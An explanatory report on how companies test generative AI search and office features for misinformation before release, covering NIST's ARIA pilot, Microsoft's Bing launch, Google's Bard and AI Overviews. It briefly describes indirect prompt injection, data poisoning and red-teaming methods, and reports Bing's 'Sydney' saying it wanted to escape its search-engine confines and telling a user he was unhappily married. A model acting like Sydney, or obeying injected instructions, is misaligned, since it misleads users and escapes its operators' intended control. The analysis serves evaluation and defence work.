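# Assessing misinformation risk before generative AI is released in search engines and office software

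## What is tested before release, and how

Search engines, phones and office programs now write text for their users. Someone who types a question into Google often gets a paragraph above the list of links, and someone with a long email thread at work can ask for a summary. Both are written by a generative AI model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Some of this text is misinformation, which means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

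More than a billion people use AI Overviews, the paragraphs at the top of Google's results, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). With that many readers even a rare error happens to somebody all the time. So companies try to find out, before they release such a feature, how often it will mislead people and how badly. (European Union law also obliges the largest search engines to assess some risks before release.)

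### From query to answer

Before a model writes an AI answer, meaning text in reply to a search, the search engine decides whether the query should get one. This step is known as triggering. Google says it shows AI Overviews where they would add something to the ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality. It tries not to show them for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, or for data voids, which are queries for which the web has little reliable material. It may also leave them off breaking news.

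The search engine next looks for web pages, rather than relying on what the model learned in training. According to Google's guide for website owners, the model sends out several related searches at once. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google's ordinary ranking systems then pick the pages. Only pages that could appear in normal search results with a snippet qualify. Some of those may also be missing, because Google has begun testing a switch that lets owners keep their sites out of AI answers, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A good source can therefore be absent for reasons unrelated to its quality.

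In grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives retrieved text along with the question and writes its answer from that text. The system attaches links to pages that are supposed to support the answer. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns users that the answers "can and will make mistakes" and tells them to check important information in more than one place.

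Office software produces summaries in much the same way. The program takes the document, email thread or meeting transcript that the user has open, or searches the files that the user has permission to read. It sends the text to the model with an instruction to summarise, then displays the summary, sometimes with links to the original passages. The user can usually check the summary against the source, but outside researchers usually can't because the sources are private, which makes office features much harder to study than search.

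### Where a falsehood gets in

Suppose someone asks a search engine, "Can I take my bike on the train to Northvale?" The town and railway are invented. The railway carries bikes free, except between seven and nine on weekday mornings, and since this spring, weekend passengers have had to book a space. Here are five ways the answer could go wrong.

| Sentence in the AI answer | How it got there | Does the cited page back it? | Is it true? |
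|---|---|---|---|
| "Bikes travel free if you wear a helmet on board." | Bad source: a joke on a forum | Yes | No |
| "The railway does not carry bikes." | Misread source: the page bans bikes from replacement buses | No | No |
| "Staff will help you lift the bike aboard." | Invented detail: no retrieved page mentions it | No | Perhaps |
| "You never need to book." | Outdated fact: the page is from last year | Yes | Not any more |
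| "Yes, you can take your bike." | Missing qualification: the model dropped the rush-hour ban | In part | Misleading at 8 a.m. |

The last two columns can differ for the same claim, which causes a lot of confusion about error rates. An unsupported claim is one that the cited or supplied sources do not back, though it may still be true, as the sentence about staff may be. A false claim is wrong about the world, even if the cited page supports it. A checker who only compares the answer with its sources will therefore miss the error in the helmet rule, and one who only looks up whether claims are true will miss the invented staff if the railway happens to employ them.

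Google writes that it designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and that they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might. Even if that is entirely right, it only prevents unsupported claims. An overview could still repeat a joke as fact or rely on an outdated page. Google partly acknowledges this in the same document, saying that its systems can misinterpret web content or miss context, and that poor material can appear when there is little reliable content on a topic (a "data void").

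The errors described so far are all accidents, but errors can also be deliberate. A taxi firm that wanted fewer cyclists on the train could publish pages announcing a ban, and the model might repeat them. NIST's generative AI companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published in 2024 as AI 600-1, describes two more technical attacks. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a page or file that the system is likely to retrieve. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the material used to train the model. The user may see the same false sentence whether it results from an accident or an attack. But an assessor who tests a sample of ordinary queries, which works reasonably well for finding accidents, can't catch an attack that nobody has mounted yet.

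NIST, the US standards agency, also supplies the definitions that many assessors use. It says "confabulation" for what people commonly call hallucination, a word that some commenters told NIST makes the software sound human. A system confabulates when it generates and confidently presents "erroneous or false content in response to prompts". The term also covers output that departs from the material supplied or contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. NIST attributes confabulation to the way models predict likely words. That explanation fits the invented staff better than the helmet joke, but the definition is wide enough to cover both if read literally.

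Its companion term, information integrity, is broader still and covers the whole range of information in a society and how people create, share and use it. According to NIST, high-integrity information separates fact from opinion and inference, makes uncertainty clear, can be traced to its sources, and gives people a reasonable idea of when it will expire. The statement "You never need to book" gives no idea of when it will expire. NIST uses "misinformation" more narrowly than is common, only for information that misleads unintentionally, and calls deliberate deception "disinformation".

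Finally, a product's error rate can differ from that of the model it is built on. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a search engine built on it withholds the AI answer for 20 of the 100, including 7 of the 10 that the model gets wrong. Users then see 80 answers with 3 errors, an error rate of under 4 percent instead of 10. Retrieval can also raise or lower the error rate, depending on what it returns. Test results for either the model or the search feature are therefore weak evidence about the other.

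### The usual order of tests

Most companies begin by testing the model on its own with a benchmark, which is a published set of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks take few resources to run, and they let a company drop a weak model early. But NIST warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. One of its examples is that passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not show that a system is reliable in that profession.

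The application then usually undergoes red teaming, in which people or other programs deliberately try to make it fail. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* uses the company's search engine, Bing, as an example. Testers had to probe GPT-4 as part of the whole Bing search experience, and they looked at what ordinary users might run into as well as what attackers could do. Microsoft's guide for developers, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, recommends testing through the real product's interface wherever possible, both with and without the safety measures switched on.

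The company next measures the failures the red team found. In this step, called systematic measurement, staff run a fixed or sampled set of prompts and compute how often a defined failure occurs. The company then releases the product in stages. Google gave AI Mode, a more conversational version of AI search, to trusted testers first, then offered it as an optional experiment, starting with paying subscribers. Production traffic, meaning what real users type into the product, arrives only once outsiders have access. From then on, the company monitors the product through user feedback and checks on live answers.

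In practice, these steps tend to be repeated. Microsoft points out that changing an application's standing instructions can alter its answers in ways that only new tests will reveal, so the red team has to start again. An error rate measured before release may no longer apply a few months later because the product has changed.

A red team's results don't show how often a system will give false answers in ordinary use. Suppose testers try 200 prompts about the Northvale train and get 30 false answers. They chose those prompts because they expected trouble, and they refined the promising ones as they went along, so the 15 percent mostly reflects their skill and patience. The share of real queries that resemble those 30 prompts could be one in ten or one in ten million, and the exercise doesn't show which. Microsoft tells teams to make sure that nobody takes specific examples "as a metric for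 the pervasiveness of that harm".

Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one successful run proves little and each prompt has to be run many times. Microsoft automated part of its testing for this reason. Repeated runs measure how often a given prompt fails, but not how often users send it.

A fixed set of test prompts can measure only the failures its designers thought of. If none of the designers considered forum jokes, the test will not detect the problems these jokes cause before release. Microsoft therefore wants a first round of manual red teaming before any measurement.

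### What goes into an error rate

The choice of test prompts probably affects the result more than anything else. A set of hard questions will produce more errors than a random sample of real searches. Wording also matters. Google notes that AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" quite differently, so a test that used only one phrasing would miss the difference.

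The assessor then has to choose whether to measure errors by claim or by response. The claim-level error rate is the share of individual factual statements that are wrong or unsupported, and a careful assessor specifies which. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error of a stated severity. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 2 percent. The response-level rate is also 2 percent if all the false claims are in two answers, but it is 20 percent if they are spread across 20 answers. In the second case, the assessor could accurately report an error rate of either 2 or 20 percent.

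The test also needs a grader, either a person or another AI model, to decide what counts as an error. Both make mistakes, but statisticians have formulas to correct for them. Finally, the test needs a severity scale, because a wrong opening time wastes an afternoon, while a recipe with nuts, written for someone with a nut allergy, could kill them. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are, so an error rate alone measures only the first part.

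### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried several of these methods side by side in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Each application went through model testing, red teaming and field testing, in which ordinary people use the system for ordinary purposes. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. All were text chatbots, so the pilot is relevant to search and office products only by analogy. The pilot was not a certification scheme, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* makes clear, and no application passed or failed.

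*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios, each a harmless proxy for a risk. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes, a proxy for guarding dangerous information. Meal Planner, which involved diets and allergies, was a proxy for systems that serve some groups worse than others. Pathfinder, the misinformation scenario, used requests for travel advice as a proxy for confabulation, so an invented landmark or an impossible itinerary counted as a failure.

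The plan also gave each level of testing its own questions. Model testing was to establish whether an application performs as its developer claims, and red teaming how many failures people can produce and under what conditions. Field testing was to measure how often people encounter harmful or helpful information in regular use. NIST had explicitly separated these roles in *AI Evaluations* (2024), writing that red teaming gives no direct insight into what happens when people use a system normally.

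The instructions in the appendices to the pilot report (NIST, 2025) show how the three kinds of test differed. For Pathfinder, the model test consisted of five scripted prompts about a trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore. Red teamers were instructed to elicit confident falsehoods, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers had to plan upcoming travel of their own. *Reality Check*, a 2025 paper on AI evaluation, describes field testing as observing people under "semi-controlled conditions across multiple sessions" and examining both what they do with the technology and whether its output is correct.

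Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the red teaming was open to any adult resident of the United States and that 457 people enrolled. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, based the published scores on far fewer people: 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with 196 sessions annotated by human experts. They converted every judgment to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined the judgments within each level of testing, mostly by averaging. An application's overall score is the highest of its three level scores.

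| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder (travel) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

These scores are not error rates, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank the applications, since each row is a different model on a different task and the scores have no margin of error. Comparing each application's scores across the tests is more useful. Meal Planner looks worst in the scripted test and best when ordinary users try it. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed problems that the experts spotted, the model may perform badly on automated single prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The last explanation has some merit, since all eight scripted prompts concern hamburgers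 and hot dogs, mostly for the Fourth of July, and one asks for them "the more raw, the better". The samples behind the high scores were also small.

Pathfinder shows the opposite pattern, which is more worrying for misinformation. It scored a perfect 0.0 on out-of-date information in the scripted test. But experts who read the field testers' conversations scored it 2.81, and those who read the red teamers' conversations scored it 3.18. The scripted test's five questions about Baltimore evidently missed a weakness that appeared when people asked about trips they had chosen themselves.

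User satisfaction was not a reliable guide to risk either. In the field tests of Pathfinder and Meal Planner, users' ratings implied less risk than experts' ratings did (1.67 against 3.06 for Pathfinder). For TV Spoilers, users' ratings implied more risk than experts' ratings did.

The annotators had trouble too. NIST collected 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues from seven annotators. One question was whether the application had broken a rule of its scenario, either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. In the uncalibrated judgments, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, so 29 percent of the definite answers were yes. They could not decide in another 111 cases. In the calibrated judgments, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times, which is 18 percent yes. That is a large difference for nominally the same question, but the two sets may not cover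 the same dialogues, so the annotators may not account for all of the difference.

The pilot was too small to show how often ordinary users of such applications run into falsehoods. NIST had written in AI 600-1 that field tests can estimate the likelihood of a risk when they involve large groups of users, and the ARIA overview mentioned possibly several thousand participants. The pilot involved only 19 people, and Schwartz and colleagues had said in advance that it would be much smaller than a full evaluation. It does provide decent evidence that the three methods produce different results for the same product, so a company relying on just one of them could be badly misled.

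Kennedy and colleagues describe a follow-up exercise on office software, held at a security conference in October 2024. The organisers picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers of the ARIA event and had them test office productivity tools submitted by four companies, using six categories from a leading AI risk typology. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the full results were never made public. NIST has continued to develop the method. In August 2026 it opened a draft evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, for public comment (NIST, 2026), and on September 18 it published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style evaluations themselves.

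## Microsoft's new Bing and Google's Bard, 2022–2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that summarized search results and could chat with users about them. Five weeks later, the company confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model (Fortune, 2023). Google also announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to some of the public on March 21. Both companies had tested their products, but both products still made embarrassing errors, some of them in the companies' own promotional material.

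### Microsoft's tests before the launch

The main source is *The new Bing* (2023), which Microsoft last updated in April, two months after the launch. It is the company's own account, written with hindsight, but it gives the order of the tests and explains one in some detail.

The work began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 without any added safeguards. They deliberately tried to get harmful answers out of the model, and they also wanted to learn what it could and couldn't do. Microsoft learned from this what its safeguards would have to handle.

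A team from several disciplines then tested the application, running what Microsoft calls "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing's AI features before anyone outside the company could try them. A separate group of "non-adversarial stress-testers" looked for shortcomings without playing the attacker. This group was probably more important for assessing misinformation, since someone looking up a train time can get a false answer without trying to provoke one. Microsoft doesn't report how many testers or prompts it used, or what either group found.

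Microsoft then turned to measurement because users would have millions of different kinds of conversations with Bing, far more than testers could try by hand. It developed new metrics for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), harmful content, and ungrounded content, its name for unsupported claims. Staff updated the measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed. Microsoft was changing Bing every day during the preview, so tests that staff could easily repeat were very useful.

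### Simulated conversations

To keep the cost of testing down, Microsoft had one model talk to Bing and another judge the result. Microsoft illustrates the method with harmful content rather than false answers. In October 2023, Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, described the same kind of pipeline more fully in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*.

Experts start by writing templates, or instructions with blanks, for conversations that might go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user searches the internet with a chatbot's help, and the blanks are the user's name, the chatbot's name and the topic. Software fills in "John", "ZBot" and "champions league schedule", then gives a language model the completed instructions, which are to play John, mention having read about the schedule, and ask ZBot for more information. The same template works for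 Hindi films or a 2007 Chevrolet pickup. A few templates and a long list of topics produce thousands of conversations.

The model playing John then talks to the system under test, which receives the messages as it would receive a customer's. The software saves each conversation.

To have GPT-4 label the conversations, Microsoft rewrote the guidelines that expert linguists normally use for labelling text. In the version that Magooda and colleagues describe, the guidelines contain a definition of the harm, worked examples, and a rule for what counts as a defect. For violent content, experts might rate severity from 1 to 10 and count anything rated 7 or above as a defect. People also label some of the conversations, and staff compare their labels with GPT-4's. For Bing, Microsoft refined the guidelines until there was "significant agreement" between the two, though it doesn't say how much. GPT-4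 then labels the remaining conversations alone.

The last step is a division:

defect rate = conversations that count as defects ÷ all conversations in the test

If 20 of 500 conversations score 7 or higher, the defect rate is 4 percent. Lowering the threshold to 5 might double the rate without any change in the product.

The templates matter even more than the threshold. Magooda and colleagues ran the pipeline on three unnamed models and got defect rates for violent content of 17.1 to 17.7 percent. The test was designed to provoke harmful content, so these rates don't mean that one in six ordinary chats turned violent. Magooda and colleagues say the rates are relative, good for comparing two systems or two versions of one system on the same templates, but unsuitable for estimating how likely a harm is in the real world. A rate of zero only means that the system passed every test in the set.

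The model simulating John may not behave like a real person, and may write even less like people from groups that are rare in its training data. GPT-4, the grader, sometimes gave the same conversation different labels on different runs, so Magooda and colleagues ran it five or seven times and took the most common answer. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake GPT-4 makes every time. Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the grader might tend to miss the same falsehoods that Bing tended to produce.

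Magooda and colleagues recommend treating the measured amount of harm as a lower bound, because missing a harmful answer is worse than flagging a harmless one. This is a reasonable precaution, but the true amount could be lower than measured, since the grader can also overcount. They saw GPT-4, which did the grading, justify scores by citing passages that weren't in the conversation.

### Measuring ungrounded answers

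Magooda and colleagues tried the method on groundedness, the part closest to misinformation. They gave the system under test a question and some files, and told it to answer only from the files and cite them. GPT-4 then scored the answer from 1, if the files contradicted it, to 5, if it followed logically from them. If GPT-4 couldn't tell without more information, it was supposed to choose a number between 1 and 5.

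That scale oddly treats claims that contradict a source differently from claims that are simply made up. In the imaginary case of the Northvale train, "The railway does not carry bikes" contradicts the railway's page and scores 1. "Staff will help you lift the bike aboard" is invented, but no page contradicts it, so under these instructions it scores somewhere in the middle. Whether such inventions count as failures then depends on the cutoff the assessor chooses. Elsewhere in the paper, however, a score of 1 simply means "not grounded".

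To check the grader, people scored 266 answers on the same scale. The results, worked out from the paper's cumulative percentages, were as follows.

| Difference between GPT-4's score and the human score | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 1 point | 20.5% |
| 2 points | 13.1% |
| 3 or 4 points | 6.4% |

The bottom row represents about 17 answers that GPT-4 and the human scored at or near opposite ends of the scale. If 5 percent of a product's answers were badly ungrounded, a grader like this one would make serious mistakes about as often as the product did, and the measured rate would be of little use without a correction.

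It's hard to say whether 60 percent agreement is good. Magooda and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they hadn't yet measured how often two humans agree. If humans also agree only 60 percent of the time, the problem is the scale, not GPT-4. The spread of scores matters too, because if most answers deserved a 5, a grader that always gave a 5 would also do well. They then compare three models on harmful content, copyrighted text and jailbreaks, but report no groundedness rate for any of them.

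Microsoft didn't publish an error rate for Bing either. It said its "early evaluations" indicated that ungrounded answers in chat might be more common for mathematical calculations, for financial information such as company earnings and share prices, and for precise details such as the dates of events or the prices of particular items. This list is useful, but it doesn't show whether Bing invented prices one time in fifty or one time in three. Outsiders had to find out for themselves, as election specialists did later that year, and the European Commission eventually demanded information about Bing's risks.

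Microsoft also defined "grounded" rather loosely. A statement counted as grounded if the search results, Bing's own fact-checked database or the recent conversation supported it. The recent conversation presumably included Bing's own replies, so if Bing invented a fact in its first reply and repeated it in its third, the repetition could count as grounded.

To reduce the harm, Microsoft relied on grounding, links, and notices advising users to check the sources. Microsoft describes no test of whether users followed the links or heeded the notices.

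### February 2023

At the launch event for the new Bing, Microsoft showed it summarising a quarterly earnings report from the clothing company Gap, and some of the figures were wrong. CNN covered the errors on February 14 in an article that *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites.

Microsoft's list of weak topics for Bing includes company earnings. Microsoft published the list after the launch and doesn't date the evaluations behind it. Staff may have already known that Bing handled earnings poorly and not told the people preparing the event, or they may have found out afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared Bing's summary with the earnings report before the event, which would have taken a few minutes.

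The more famous failure came in a long conversation between Bing and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Bing wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was "not happily married" (Fortune, 2023). Other users got rude and aggressive replies. The exchange with Roose was minor as misinformation, because few people would ask Bing about his marriage, but it was a serious failure of testing, because Bing had been through many rounds of red teaming and still behaved in a way that its makers seemed not to expect.

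Microsoft writes that it learned during the preview that very long chats could produce answers that were repetitive, unhelpful or "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". It doesn't say how long the simulated conversations before launch were. In the published template, a simulated user asks about a topic and then asks for more about it. Real people change the subject and keep going to see what happens, so a test that only follows this template could miss behavior like a declaration of love, even if it ran for months.

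Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The limits were crude and did not change the model's underlying behaviour, but they kept most users out of the long conversations in which it appeared.

Releasing a product to a limited group first is supposed to catch problems like these, and to that extent the staged release worked. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the approach that month, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes the remark as an example of companies testing on the public. Mehdi had a point, since no laboratory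 test would have had users as varied or as persistent as the public. But a preview only limits the damage if the company fixes the problems it finds before giving more people access. By February 22, two weeks after the launch, Microsoft was already bringing the chatbot to phones, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023).

### The trial in India

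The case for releasing Bing as a preview to learn from it is weaker if the public had already used an earlier version. In November 2022, three months before the launch, people in India were chatting with a version of Bing called Sydney, and some of them got replies similar to those that caused controversy in February 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that the problems were already evident in November.

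How bad this looks depends on which model the November users had. Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and that the trial informed its work on the new Bing. If the November users also had an older model, their complaints were about a different system and may not have seemed relevant. If they had GPT-4, Microsoft had field-tested something close to the final product and either missed or disregarded the result.

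OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the trial through reports of Bing acting strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

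The New Yorker returned to the story in April 2026, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. It reported that an OpenAI employee took aside Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. According to the article, Microsoft had released the model there without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

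So Shaw was wrong about the model, and the approval Shaw described was for a later release. The Indian trial probably went ahead without the board's approval. However, the named witnesses all come from OpenAI, and Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" suggests that the two companies were still working out their review process, so they may not have agreed on what approval Microsoft needed. I think the lack of approval mattered less to the quality of the assessment than the lack of follow-up.

 

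Users had complained about the behaviour that later made headlines, and the product still behaved that way when it was released to the rest of the world.

### Warnings inside Microsoft

Ethicists and other employees also warned Microsoft in writing in the spring of 2022, about ten months before Bard came out, that the model for a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, make people worse at thinking critically and weaken society's shared basis of fact, according to an April 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some staff argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave untrue details. OpenAI also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if Bing used OpenAI's early model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised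 in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

After the launch, Microsoft's ethics team recorded further concerns, including that inaccurate answers could mislead users and that people could rely too much on the tool. Microsoft had moved most of the team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who ran the company's Office of Responsible AI, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

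The warning about untrue details in search proved largely accurate, and Microsoft had a metric for such errors. The larger warnings, such as the one about a decline in critical thinking, are harder to judge. Microsoft's pipeline scored conversations one at a time, so it couldn't have detected such a decline however good the grader was, and Microsoft describes no other test that could have.

### Bard

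Google's trouble started with a short advertisement that showed Bard answering a question about which James Webb Space Telescope findings to share with a nine-year-old. Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004, as Neuron Makers explains, and astronomers pointed out the mistake almost at once.

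As with the Gap figures, the company had chosen the example and could have checked it. If one answer in a hundred contained an error, ten unchecked answers would include at least one error about 10 percent of the time. Two companies published wrong answers in the same month, so either both were rather unlucky or errors were much more common than one in a hundred. This evidence is weak, but outsiders had little else to judge by.

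Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that Google staff were unhappy about the "demoralizing" demonstration. Their managers told them that Bard was "not search". That might have justified a lower standard of accuracy for tasks such as writing poems, but Google had advertised Bard with a factual question.

Before opening Bard to the public, Google asked about 80,000 employees to try it, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. Bloomberg obtained some of their comments, which appear in Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. A third said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted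 a message calling Bard "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed.

The comments from Google's 80,000-person test of Bard can't be turned into an error rate, because people post their worst results and the total number of questions they asked is unknown. The comments do show that dangerous answers were easy to find, which may be all a company needs to know when the subject is scuba diving. Some other staff thought that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

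Accounts of the formal review conflict. In March two reviewers from the Responsible Innovation group submitted a risk evaluation and recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard wasn't ready. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

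These replies dispute the motive and the severity more than the central fact, and Gennai, as quoted, doesn't deny removing the recommendation. If the senior leaders saw only the edited version, they decided without knowing that the people who had studied the risks most closely wanted to stop. Google also gave reviewers no say over the launch, on the grounds that Bard was an experiment.

Insurance Journal also describes how Google scored products for readiness. Products had to score 100 percent on child safety, while Gennai suggested in December 2022 that 80 or 85 percent on "fairness" might be enough to launch. The article mentions no threshold for factual accuracy.

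### What Microsoft's red team concluded later

Microsoft's AI red team continued its work after Bing and had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons, several of them relevant to what went wrong in 2023.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. If a system produces the same harmful text for both, they think the ordinary user's case is probably worse, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Like NIST, they also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A red team can find harms that nobody has yet defined, and these may then become the basis for a benchmark. In the long Bing chats, the public found harms of this kind.

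Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the team can learn little from a single bad answer. The team doesn't know how often it would recur, and often can't tell why the prompt produced it or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. An ordinary security flaw is usually much easier to reproduce, explain and rank.

Their experience with automated grading also casts some doubt on the Bing pipeline. They report that models grade well on simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team has had to bring in experts. Harmful content, which Microsoft used to illustrate its method in 2023, is therefore easier for a model to grade than a subtle error about a drug dose.

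Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can be made to produce anything. This security risk applies to search engines because they take their input from the open web, nearly all of which is untrusted. Bullwinkel and colleagues have used indirect prompt injection to change what systems do, and they warn that a scammer could do the same to a program that summarises email.

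The paper's five case studies cover dangerous instructions, automated scams, a user in distress, gender bias in images, and a conventional software flaw. None is about a plain factual error. This omission is understandable for a team that grew out of security work, but it means even a very good red team may leave everyday inaccuracy largely to others.

Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues (2024) are more sceptical. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they review recent exercises and the research literature, and argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", though they accept that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors. Microsoft's account of Bing is open to this criticism. The "numerous rounds" it mentions may have been excellent, but outsiders cannot tell without the findings or a statement of what result would have delayed the launch.

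Microsoft now reports on its pre-release reviews every year. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that these reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every model in its Phi series. The third and latest edition came out at the start of September 2026 (Lagonsin, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, 2026). In that edition, *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft writes that it has strengthened these reviews and rebuilt its internal standard so that the requirements can adapt to new capabilities.

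Its example is Copilot Health, a feature for health questions. Before releasing it in phases, Microsoft consulted everyday users and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries about whether its answers were clear, helpful and safe. This follows the red team's advice to use specialists where models grade poorly. However, the number of clinicians measures only effort, and a patient would still want to know how often the answers are wrong.

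## Google's own tests of AI Overviews

Google moved more slowly with its search engine than it had with Bard. In May 2023 it began offering AI answers in search as an experiment called the Search Generative Experience (SGE), which people had to join through its Search Labs programme. A year later it renamed the feature AI Overviews and switched it on for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing answers that advised eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

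In a post on May 30, 2024, Google said that before launching AI Overviews it had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of real search traffic. It could also draw on a year of use by volunteers and on thousands of human raters. Each of these methods catches some errors, but none caught the answer about eating rocks.

### Volunteers and raters

Through Search Labs, Google collected a year of real questions from people who wanted answers, which no red team can supply. *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, October 2023), a Google paper, lists weaknesses that the company had seen or expected. SGE sometimes found a suitable page but misinterpreted it slightly, which changed the meaning, and it sometimes misrepresented facts.

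The volunteers were probably warier than most people who use search, because they had chosen to try something experimental and a notice above each answer warned them that its quality might vary. They also saw fewer risky answers. Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience* found that SGE often declined medical and financial questions, and that for some queries it asked whether the user wanted an AI answer before writing one. A year with few reported problems under those conditions is weak evidence about a feature that appears without the user asking for it.

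Google also pays more than 10,000 outside "search quality raters" around the world to judge its results. They must pass a test on its published guidelines before they start. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes a typical task. Google samples perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two results pages for each, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change. If the query is "carrot cake recipe", a rater considers whether the instructions are easy to follow, then looks up whether the author knows about baking.

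In 2023 Google ran 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side comparisons, according to its page *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. These totals cover every kind of change to Search, and the page doesn't give a separate count for AI answers. In September 2025 Google added examples of how to rate AI Overviews to its guidelines for search quality raters, which were then 182 pages long, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

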